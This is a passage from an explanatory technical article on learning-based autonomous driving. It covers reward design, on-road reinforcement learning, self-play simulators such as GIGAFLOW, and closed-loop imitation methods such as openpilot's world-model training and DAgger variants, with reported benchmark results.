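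Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A much larger crash penalty can stop learning altogether, because a policy crashes often early in training and standing still may become the best behaviour it can find. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Demonstrations can supply the starting policy, and BC-SAC uses them throughout training.

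If a car earns points for progress but loses none for going back, it can also exploit the reward by driving in circles and collecting the same points repeatedly. Knox and colleagues recommend methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. One that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 gives each state a score and adds the change in score to the reward, so a loop that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra when rewards are not discounted.

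Driving rewards are commonly designed by trial and error. Researchers on eight of the papers described how they designed theirs, and all eight had adjusted the reward until the learned driving looked satisfactory. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, some of which it considers impractical to carry out by hand. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists combining safety, comfort, efficiency and legality into one number as a source of biased training.

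### Eleven attempts on a private road

The British company Wayve tried learning from results, without demonstrations, on a real car. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, on 250 metres of private road and limited it to 10 kilometres per hour. The policy received one camera image and the car's speed and steering angle, and it chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

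The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the undiscounted return was the distance covered before the takeover. A second network, the *critic*, estimated the discounted return of each possible action, and training shifted the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Random noise in the steering and speed made the car try different actions. While the safety driver returned the car to the lane centre, the computer spent about 25 seconds on training.

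| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The most successful version used another network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. After 11 episodes, the policy drove the whole 250 metres without a takeover.

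Eleven is far fewer than 3,900, but the problem was also far easier. A car that steered at random needed a takeover about every seven metres, so the effects of its steering were large and appeared almost at once. The discount factor was 0.9, which reduces a reward 22 decisions ahead to about a tenth of its value. The safety driver also helped with credit assignment. If an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as making way for another vehicle, the driver could delete the episode and restore the previous policy.

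Kendall and colleagues had tuned the settings in a simulator beforehand, and they report only the best result for each version. They call their reward "incredibly sparse" because the informative events were the takeovers, although the car received some reward at every step. They expected takeovers to become rarer as the car improved, leaving less to learn from. The reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' parked-car test, because a drive that fails after 125 metres scores higher than no drive.

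A year later, Wayve moved to city streets with a policy trained by behaviour cloning and given a route map, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023).

### CRAFT: scoring the paths the car did not take

Recent methods often train a policy on demonstrations, then use rewards to improve it. Even then, using sparse rewards to train the policy to generate whole paths is notoriously difficult, according to *RAD-2* (2026). That method uses rewards to train a network that evaluates proposed paths, which is a smaller problem than learning to generate them.

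Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, also train only the part of a policy that chooses among candidates. In each state the policy reaches in CARLA, the car follows one candidate path. A separate, simpler simulation then plays each candidate forward for two seconds and scores it for progress, lane position, traffic rules and collisions. If candidate $g$ scores $R_g$, its weight in training is

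$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' scores in that state. Three paths with scores of 10, 4 and −20 get weights of about 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The mean acts as a baseline for that exact moment, so nothing that happens later in the drive adds noise, and every candidate gets a weight, including those the car didn't follow.

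These scores are dense but biased, because nearby vehicles in the simple simulation briefly continue as they were and then slow down, whatever the car does. CRAFT therefore adds a sparse correction from the actual CARLA drive, with penalties for events such as collisions and running red lights. A collision gives the decision at that moment a weight of −0.625, and each earlier decision gets 80 percent of the weight of the one after it, so a decision ten steps earlier gets about −0.07. A third part of the training keeps the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself, which starts as the imitation-trained policy.

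Chen and colleagues improved three imitation-trained policies this way and tested them on a modified version of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. For one of them, SparseDriveV2, they report:

| Further training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.43 | 45.45% |
| REINFORCE++ (later rewards minus the average) | 66.60 | 46.36% |
| PPO (learned value estimates) | 67.44 | 49.09% |
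| GRPO (candidate scores only) | 68.40 | 48.18% |
| CRAFT (candidate scores and correction) | 71.10 | 50.45% |

CRAFT also had the highest driving score and success rate for the other two policies, raising their success rates from 53.64 to 56.36 percent and from 40.45 to 46.36 percent. However, its lead over the best alternative is small. For SparseDriveV2, CRAFT succeeded on three more routes than PPO. The comparison used one random seed, and Codevilla and colleagues had found that retraining the same network with a different seed could change its success rate considerably.

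The table also doesn't compare dense rewards with sparse ones, because PPO and REINFORCE++ used a dense reward too, applied to the paths the car actually drove. The difference between GRPO and CRAFT is more informative, because adding the sparse penalties raised the driving score by 2.7 points, more than the candidate scores alone had added. Chen and colleagues did not test the penalties without the candidate scores, so the effect of the penalties alone is unclear.

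## BC-SAC and GIGAFLOW: adding rewards to demonstrations, or replacing them

CRAFT used rewards to refine policies already trained on demonstrations. Two other projects relied more on rewards. Waymo's BC-SAC (2022) trains a policy on rewards and demonstrations at the same time. Apple's GIGAFLOW (2025) trains its policy without human driving data, yet that policy had fewer collisions than a behaviour-cloned one in simulations built from recorded human driving.

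### Two terms in one objective

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, train the BC-SAC policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G(\tau)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j)$$

The first term is the expected value of the discounted return $G$ when the policy drives. The second is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, averaged over the $M$ state-action pairs in the demonstrations. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrations count. The objective is pure reinforcement learning when $\lambda = 0$ and close to plain behaviour cloning when $\lambda$ is very large.

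The reward term applies even in states the demonstrations don't cover. For example, if the car drifts to within half a metre of a row of parked cars, where no recorded driver went, the imitation term has no example from there, but the reward term still penalises the car for being too close. In ordinary driving both terms apply.

The reward covers only safety:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\; 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

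Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that passes 40 centimetres from a parked van gets −0.6 at that step, and one that is half a metre inside the road edge gets −0.5. With more than a metre of clearance on all sides, the reward is zero. Because the penalty begins before the car hits anything or leaves the road, it gives feedback at more steps than a score for crashes alone, and Lu and colleagues found that it led to fewer failures.

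This reward alone would be a poor description of driving. It ignores progress, traffic lights and comfort, and a car parked well away from everything gets the highest possible score. The policy has to learn the rest from the demonstrations.

SAC stands for Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning method that trains the policy with a critic, as Wayve's did, and adds a bonus for varied actions. Lu and colleagues made eight updates from the reward for every update from the demonstrations. Their discount factor was only 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate at which the recordings were sampled, a penalty two seconds ahead counts for about 8 percent of its full value, so the method mostly has to connect penalties with the actions just before them.

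### Failures in easy and hard scenes

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Lu and colleagues ranked 4 million scenes by difficulty, using a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planning programs would crash or nearly crash if it drove the scene again in simulation. They built test sets from the hardest 1, 10 and 50 percent.

"Imitation Is Not Enough" compares BC-SAC with behaviour cloning, SAC without demonstrations, and MGAIL. MGAIL is a form of closed-loop imitation in which the policy drives in simulation and is trained to make its states and actions hard to tell apart from the expert's. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10 percent of scenes. The last column compares the distance the car drove along the route with the human driver's.

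| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (closed-loop imitation) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest group, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL, 40 percent less often than SAC and 55 percent less often than behaviour cloning. Lu and colleagues' headline figure of "over 38%" is therefore the improvement over MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods.

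Across all scenes, the best imitation method did at least as well as BC-SAC. MGAIL failed slightly less often, though the difference is within the variation between training runs, and it covered more of the route. Most city driving is routine and the demonstrations contain plenty of it, so there was little left for a reward to correct. (The set of all scenes came from different recordings than the other three, which may be why most of the failure rates rise again in that column.)

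The reward helped more when training data was scarcer. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1 percent of scenes, about 40,000 instead of 400,000, the failure rate on the hardest 10 percent rose from 3.45 to 7.84 percent for behaviour cloning and from 2.01 to 2.96 percent for BC-SAC.

Without demonstrations to make up for a limited reward, SAC covered only 71 percent of the distance the human drivers did, swerved, and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. BC-SAC was also slower than the human drivers, but adding a small reward for progress corrected much of this without causing many more failures.

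Some of the collisions may be artefacts of the simulation. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so if the policy braked earlier than the human driver had, another car could hit its vehicle where a real driver might have braked. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause, and such collisions accounted for 15 of BC-SAC's and six of MGAIL's. They name reactive traffic as a next step, and GIGAFLOW includes it.

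### One network for all the traffic

In *self-play*, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, as the best chess and Go programs have done. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues applied this idea to traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on a map, each with its own destination and all controlled by the same network. At first they all drive badly. As the network improves, they all drive better, and the situations become harder without anyone having to design them.

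Like other policy-gradient training, self-play avoids covariate shift, at least in the simulator where the policy trained. It also creates many dangerous situations, which are rare in recordings of careful human drivers.

If all the copies behaved alike, though, the policy would learn to cope with only one kind of driver. GIGAFLOW therefore gives each road user its own size and its own reward weights. The network can observe the sizes of nearby road users but not their reward weights, which it receives only for the vehicle it is controlling. The penalty for a collision at speed $v$, for instance, is

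$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point, or one waypoint, and costs the most careful driver 4. Some drivers also malfunction. Up to 5 percent occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 percent sometimes brake hard for no reason.

The reward has nine terms, which cover waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, position and direction in the lane, forward speed, reversing, red lights and time spent moving. Several apply at nearly every step, so the reward is fairly dense.

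A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. That is roughly 180 times the distance in the Waymo dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used. At the reported rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

Most of this driving was uneventful. On an empty straight road the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so decisions there get scores near zero and barely change the policy. GIGAFLOW discarded about 80 percent of its decisions for this reason, which more than doubled training speed. Even so, difficult skills took a long time to learn. In a test where a blockage forced several highway lanes into one, every vehicle got through reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

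### Better scores than cloned drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three sets of simulated drives, without further training on any of them. On long CARLA routes, it had a driving score of 92, compared with 83 for the best earlier program, which also received exact positions. On nuPlan, which uses recordings from four cities, it scored 93.8, compared with a previous best of 92.2.

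Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, allows the most direct comparison with imitation. A behaviour-cloned policy collided in 4.59 percent of scenes and left the road in 1.11 percent. Both figures were 0.43 percent for GIGAFLOW's policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of its collisions and judged that it could have avoided five. Many of the others occurred in scenes that began with two road users overlapping.

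This is good evidence that a policy can drive competently in simulation without demonstrations, but it doesn't show that the policy can drive among people. The paper describes these tests as taking place "amidst recorded human drivers". The other vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax started where real vehicles had been, and in Waymax they also followed the recorded paths, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model set their speed from the gap to the vehicle in front. The policy had never trained against this formula, so the tests show that it can handle unfamiliar traffic, though vehicles controlled by the formula behave more regularly than human drivers.

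In one of the paper's tests, the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. Copies of the policy with cautious settings made up all the traffic in that test, so the result measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

GIGAFLOW's training still relied on human knowledge. People chose the reward terms, watched videos of the failures and adjusted the simulator. For example, they limited red lights to ten seconds, because a policy trained to discount future rewards might otherwise learn to run longer ones rather than wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but later researchers consider its nine terms a large amount of hand design.

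### A second attempt, in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar driver for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's on a detailed map of the city, with far less simulated driving. Their better network scored 23 on the long CARLA routes.

Much of that gap came from traffic rules. In training, a red light was a line across the car's own lane, with a penalty for crossing it. Sometimes the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest occurred because their simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. Training also included no penalty at stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from give-way signs.

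The second attempt at self-play supports the first on collisions and staying on the road. Its better network scored 96.4 percent on a Waymax measure that combines distance covered with the share of scenes in which the car neither collides nor leaves the road. Behaviour cloning scored at most 94.3 percent and GIGAFLOW scored 99.2 percent, so even a much weaker version of self-play did better than cloning on this measure.

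Sisask and colleagues found that the policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, unless they had randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration during training. A real car differs from the training simulator in many more ways than CARLA does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world until someone has applied methods for transferring them there.

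### Who gives way?

Simulated drivers that learn only from one another can settle on rules that human drivers don't follow. If they all gave way to traffic from side roads, they could avoid colliding with one another, but a human driver who met one would not know what to expect. *SPACeR* (2025), which describes a self-play method anchored to a model of human driving, identifies this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

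Sisask and colleagues saw something close to this in Tartu, where they set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car at a give-way line, with the same policy driving both. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. When they hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy was also inconsistent with pedestrians, stopping for 39 percent of those waiting at a crossing.

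Cusumano-Towner and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that their policy's driving is surprisingly human-like. In a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, ahead of several models trained on human data. The best model scored 0.66 and the recordings themselves 0.72. But traffic that never moves scores 0.50, so the range of scores is narrower than it looks. On the speed part of the test, the policy scored 0.26 and the recordings 0.56.

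They also suggest combining self-play with recorded driving. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, later worked on such a method, described in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues first clone a policy, called the anchor, from a small amount of human driving. They then train a new policy by self-play with the loss

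$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. BC-SAC compares the policy with human actions in recorded states. This loss compares it with the anchor in the states that the policy itself reaches. The anchor drives badly by itself, but the reward can outweigh it where its actions would lead to a crash.

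The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. In the test, the policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Method | Human driving used | Collisions caused by the policy | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
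| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then closed-loop training | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation, then closed-loop training | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the policy left the road more often. The share of drives that reached the goal without either failure rose only from 96.7 to 96.8 percent, and to 97.3 percent with three hours of data.

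The policy's driving style changed more. Without the anchor, it finished its drives in 38 decisions on average and squeezed through narrow gaps, whereas with the anchor it took 64, kept more distance and gave way at junctions. Discounted rewards favour arriving as early as possible, and most people don't drive that way.

The version without human data lacked GIGAFLOW's rewards for lane position and comfort and its variety of drivers, so its 2.1 percent collision rate can't be used to estimate how often GIGAFLOW's policy would collide in the same test. Cornelisse and colleagues present the anchor as a replacement for designing those features. The test also shared a weakness with BC-SAC's, because recorded traffic can't react. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the collision rate with the anchor rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

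*TerraZero* (2026) continues self-play without demonstrations, arguing that imitation losses tie a policy to recorded behaviour and keep it from exploring further. It also criticises GIGAFLOW for using only synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics, although GIGAFLOW did vary how strongly each vehicle responded to throttle and steering.

### From exact positions to camera images

None of these policies had to find other cars in an image. GIGAFLOW's network receives a list of nearby vehicles with their sizes, positions and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) argues that hardly any on-board sensors could supply such a list. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that they limited the list to the 20 nearest road users and randomly removed parts of the map in training. They also report that the policy coped with missing or wrong traffic-light states in the nuPlan and Waymax recordings. But they agree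 that a working system would need a much more accurate model of perception, and propose combining self-play with simulated camera images.

The obstacle is speed, since self-play needs billions of steps and realistic images are slow to produce. *Pictura* therefore draws lanes and vehicles only as simple shapes, seen from the car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains on images from the car's viewpoint, with many copies of the policy driving together. To reduce the number of simulated steps needed, it replaces reinforcement learning with a method based on DAgger, so the policy again learns from labels for the states it has reached.

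## openpilot and other drivers corrected on their own simulated drives

When software serves as the expert, DAgger can run entirely in a simulator, starting from a behaviour-cloned policy. Training is still supervised learning, so it needs no reward.

The hard part is finding a training target for each state the policy reaches. Suppose the car on the country road has drifted half a metre to the right and is a second behind the human driver who made the recording. The recording contains no target for this state. Recent methods get one from the human's later position, from a map, or from another policy that already drives well.

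### openpilot and the anchored future

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It steers many ordinary production cars while the driver keeps watching the road. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how comma.ai trains the steering policy from human driving, without hand-written driving rules.

comma.ai built two simulators from recorded drives. One is a modern version of ALVINN's shifted pictures. Instead of assuming flat ground, comma.ai estimates the distance to every point in the image and redraws the scene from wherever the policy has taken the car. This works up to about four metres from the recorded position. Night scenes suffer most, because the software moves surfaces without recalculating the light that falls on them.

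The other simulator is a world model, here a network that generates the next camera image. The main version has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. At each step, it receives the last two seconds of images and positions, the position the car moves to next, and one second of the real recording from a few seconds later. That later second *anchors* the simulation, because the generated video has to join up with the real footage.

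comma.ai also uses the anchor to compute a training target. The network's second output is a planned path for the car. Since the network receives the human driver's later position, it can plan a path there from wherever the simulated car is. If the car is half a metre too far right and the human was in the lane centre three seconds later, the path moves it half a metre left over three seconds. comma.ai converts this path into a steering curvature and an acceleration, and trains the policy to output the same values. The policy receives only the last two seconds of camera images and no information about the future, so it must learn which views of the road require a correction.

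Goff and colleagues report that without the anchor, the planned paths don't lead back from bad states. This is unsurprising, because a planner without the anchor is just another network trained to copy good driving.

During training, many copies of the policy drive at once, each until it reaches the anchored second of its recording. A central program collects the drives, updates the weights and sends out the new policy. The simulation varies the steering delay and disturbances such as wind to prepare the policy for real cars.

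World models also have compounding errors, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. comma.ai added noise to the past images in 30 percent of the training examples, so the network learned to produce good images from flawed ones. Goff and colleagues call the added noise essential.

A policy can also learn to steer using the distortions in the redrawn images, as NVIDIA's networks did in 2019. NVIDIA responded by changing the labels. comma.ai instead added noise to the output of the image-processing part, which limits that output to about 700 bits, roughly the storage needed for 90 letters of plain text. This is meant to leave too little room for details that are useful only in the simulator.

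Goff and colleagues compared three policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that had supplied none of the training drives:

| Training | Settled into a good lane position | Completed a lane change | Average open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Closed loop, redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Closed loop, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

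The cloned policy predicted human driving best but passed 13 of the 44 driving tests, while the policy trained in the world model passed 43 despite predicting human driving worst. The tests covered only steering, and they measured the ability to recover because they started the car slightly out of position.

comma.ai also released both closed-loop policies to openpilot users. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 47,047 trips with one and 40,026 with the other, and had the system switched on for 48 and 52 percent of the distance. People evidently found the steering useful. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and a conventional cruise control handled the speed, so the figures measure neither safety nor complete driving.

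### Lao Siji: five rounds in reconstructed streets

openpilot follows a lane well but can't turn at a junction, because it has no route input. The *Lao Siji* project, named after Chinese slang for an experienced driver, set out to add this ability. The team, at Southeast University in Nanjing, entered the result in a 2026 competition run by NVIDIA and came third.

The competition used AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and renders what the car's cameras would see from each new position. Other road users repeat their recorded movements. The team left openpilot's image-processing network unchanged, added inputs for the route and the car's own motion, and trained about 5 percent of the parameters.

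The team's starting policy learned from human recordings, including views from slightly displaced positions. In each of five rounds of closed-loop driving that followed, the latest policy drove once through every training scene, and the team kept the states it reached before its first serious mistake. They then retrained from openpilot's original weights on everything collected so far.

In three of the rounds, each usable state got a target path computed from a map. The path leads back to the centreline of the route, shifted by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position in the lane. The program tries to complete the correction in 2 seconds, then 2.5, then 3, and takes the shortest time that keeps the sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. For a car travelling parallel to a straight road at constant speed, a smooth correction of this kind has a peak sideways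 acceleration of about

$$a_{\max} \approx 5.77\,\frac{d}{h^2}$$

where $d$ is the offset and $h$ is the time allowed. An offset of 1.2 metres needs 1.7 metres per second squared over 2 seconds, which is acceptable. An offset of 4 metres would need 5.8, so the program allows 2.5 seconds, which lowers the peak to 3.7.

A state gets no target if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off the reference path, or if the correction would pass closer to an obstacle than the human did. These checks discard states where the teacher's correction would be unreliable, but also remove some of the worst situations from training.

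The other two rounds had no target path. The policy only paid a penalty when its planned path brought the car's body too close to something:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{body}} = \max(0,\; 0.3 - c)$$

Here $c$ is the clearance in metres from the road edge or another road user. A plan that passes 10 centimetres from a kerb has a loss of 0.2, and one with more than 30 centimetres of clearance has none. (The first round also penalised entering a wrong lane.) Training can reduce the loss only by moving the path sideways. If it could also shorten the path, the policy might learn to avoid obstacles by stopping.

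In closed loop, the original openpilot model's plan already decayed towards a standstill. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from real recordings, the model covered only 22 percent of its routes on average. It often stalled, which also made its driving look better in the collision figures than it was.

The team doesn't identify the cause. Compounding error could produce this pattern. If each plan is 1 percent slower than the car's current speed and the car follows it ten times a second, the speed halves about every seven seconds, though no single plan looks badly wrong. Causal confusion, as in the cars that stopped and never restarted in CARLA, could have much the same effect. An open-loop test would not reveal either problem. The rendered images and the missing route may also have contributed.

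To counter the decay, the map teacher raises the planned speed when the policy lags and has nothing to yield to, basing the new speed on the pace of the human driver or of traffic going the same way. It never lowers the planned speed. When the policy drives, separate rules limit its speed in bends and behind other vehicles.

The team tested the policy on 433 scenes not used in training. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres from the route. Otherwise, it scored up to 1, depending on the car's progress.

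| Policy | Average score | Scenes that scored zero | Left the road or route | Caused a front collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After the closed-loop rounds | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

Training on recordings alone produced most of the improvement, partly because it taught the policy to use a route. The closed-loop rounds then removed more than two thirds of the remaining failures in which the car left the road or the route, and most of this gain came in the first two. Front collisions didn't change, which is consistent with the lack of braking examples in the training targets.

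The team then removed individual parts of the final training. Removing the map teacher's targets lowered the score by 0.117, almost to its level before closed-loop training. Removing the penalty-only samples lowered it by 0.008, too little to distinguish from chance. But in a policy trained without any teacher targets, the same samples raised the score by 0.111. A clearance penalty can therefore partly replace a teacher but adds little alongside one.

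The rules that control speed mattered even more. When the team removed the limit on speed behind other vehicles, front collisions rose from 15 to 76. The final score therefore reflects both the learned policy and its speed rules. But the closed-loop gain doesn't depend on those rules, since the score still rose from 0.466 to 0.785 when the team passed the policy's plans directly to the simulator.

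The same 433 scenes were also used to choose the method, so the 0.907 score may be somewhat optimistic. On HUGSIM, which was not used in training, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, matching the two best rivals tested.

### Staying near the recording, or drifting away from it

A recorded drive can supply targets without a map teacher if the simulated car stays close to it. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CAT-K, for Closest Among Top-K. Its main policy controls simulated traffic by choosing among 2,048 half-second movements. During training drives, the program carries out whichever of the policy's 32 most likely movements ends nearest the recorded position. The target is whichever of all 2,048 movements would end nearest. Training this way raised a score for realistic traffic from 0.758 to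 0.762. When the policy instead chose at random among its five most likely movements, the same kind of target lowered the score to 0.648. If the simulated car goes straight on where the recorded car turned left, a target that pulls it back towards the left turn no longer shows it how to drive sensibly. In a separate test with a policy that drives a single car, CAT-K cut collisions by 25.7 percent and off-road driving by 33.9 percent. The off-road figure is weak evidence, because it amounts to roughly three of the 880 test scenes instead of five.

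CAT-K needs a policy with distinct options and an exact model of how each action moves the car. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. It samples several plans from the policy and follows the one closest to the recording. If no plan comes close enough, it blends the chosen plan with the recorded path. The whole guided drive then becomes a new demonstration, and the target in each state is what the car went on to do. In AlpaSim scenes that the policy had not trained on, training on these drives raised the driving score by 41 percent and cut collisions by 54 percent. Collecting the drives only once takes much less simulation than collecting them repeatedly throughout training, but in the paper's traffic simulation test it gave only about half the gain, which was already small.

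In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) let the simulated car drift freely and still use the recorded future as the target. Their network predicts six seconds of the car's path. The car follows the prediction for two seconds, the network predicts again from wherever the car is, and training compares the new prediction with the rest of the recording. This closed-loop training reduced collisions by 17 to 35 percent across three datasets, and off-road driving by 10 to 67 percent, when the networks made a new prediction every half second in testing. The training made little difference when the networks predicted only once, as expected if the benefit comes from handling their own errors.

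This result seems to conflict with CAT-K's failure under free driving. A likely explanation is that Yadav and colleagues begin each training drive with the network's predicted path closest to the recording. The car then usually takes the same turn as the human, and six seconds gives it little time to get far from the recorded path.

They also found that if training can adjust an earlier prediction to make the next one easier, the network may learn to arrive in convenient states instead of learning to recover. Networks trained this way had their fewest collisions when they replanned at exactly the interval used in training. Blocking such adjustments produced networks that worked better when they replanned more often.

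### Teachers that can drive from any state

A policy that already drives well can teach a student policy by supplying a target wherever the student ends up, without needing a nearby recording. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) train such a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator that draws no images. The teacher receives only a map and the positions of other road users, so its practice takes little compute. The student then drives in AlpaSim with cameras. For each state the student reaches, the program starts the teacher from the same position and uses the path it drives as the target. On 441 test scenes, this raised the score of one camera-based policy from 26.5 to 41.8 percent and that of another from 3.9 to 37.1 percent. A method based on RoaD's blending reached 32.9 and 30.7 percent.

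Da Col and colleagues also tried further behaviour cloning on the same training scenes. For the first policy, this cut the average open-loop error from 4.34 to 0.60 metres but lowered the driving score from 26.5 to 12.8 percent. For the second, it raised the score from 3.9 to 25.2 percent. Much of the second policy's improvement may therefore have come from adapting to AlpaSim's images and scenes.

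In a separate test without images, the student needed 6,800 practice drives to reach 95 percent of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. The comparison leaves out the teacher's training, which took 22 million drives. The method therefore saves time by reducing the slowest part, driving with rendered images. In AlpaSim, each round took 524 seconds for simulated driving, 13.5 for computing targets and 6 for updating the student.

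An expert program that drives well can still give a student poor corrections. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) simulated what the usual expert program would have done in the moments before a student policy crashed in CARLA. Roughly 30 percent of its plans still led to a collision, because the program mostly brakes along a fixed route. Their replacement also tries paths shifted to the side and lower speeds in junctions. It simulates each option and keeps those without a collision. In some of the drives, it takes over only near the last moment when a safe option remains. Training on its plans raised the student's success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3 to 73.5 percent and doubled its driving score on much longer routes, from 22 to 44. In scenarios unlike those in training, success rose from 55 to 66 percent.

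### Hidden cyclists, late cars and swerving brakes

A teacher can react to things that the student can't observe. Suppose a teacher with exact positions brakes at 6 metres per second squared only when a cyclist is about to come out from behind a hedge, which happens on one drive in 20. The student's camera shows the same hedge every time. A student trained with squared error would minimize its error by braking at the average, 0.3 metres per second squared, at every hedge, which is too weak to protect the cyclist.

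Zhong and colleagues therefore restrict their expert to road users within the student's field of view. This lowers the expert's own success rate on Bench2Drive routes to 81.8 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for the usual expert. But its student succeeds on 73.5 percent of routes, compared with 66.7 percent for the usual expert's student. The two experts also differ in their plans and in when they take over. When Zhong and colleagues removed only the field-of-view restriction, the student's success rate fell to 69.9 percent, a difference of about eight routes in 220.

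Memory can cause the same problem. Da Col and colleagues tried teachers that remember earlier parts of a drive, and these scored higher than their main teacher, which reacts only to the current state. But students of the teachers with memory did worse, covering 56 to 66 percent of their teacher's distance between infractions, compared with 90 percent for students of the memoryless teacher. A teacher placed in the middle of a student's drive has no memory of how the car got there. The teachers with memory also drove more jerkily, so memory may not be the whole reason.

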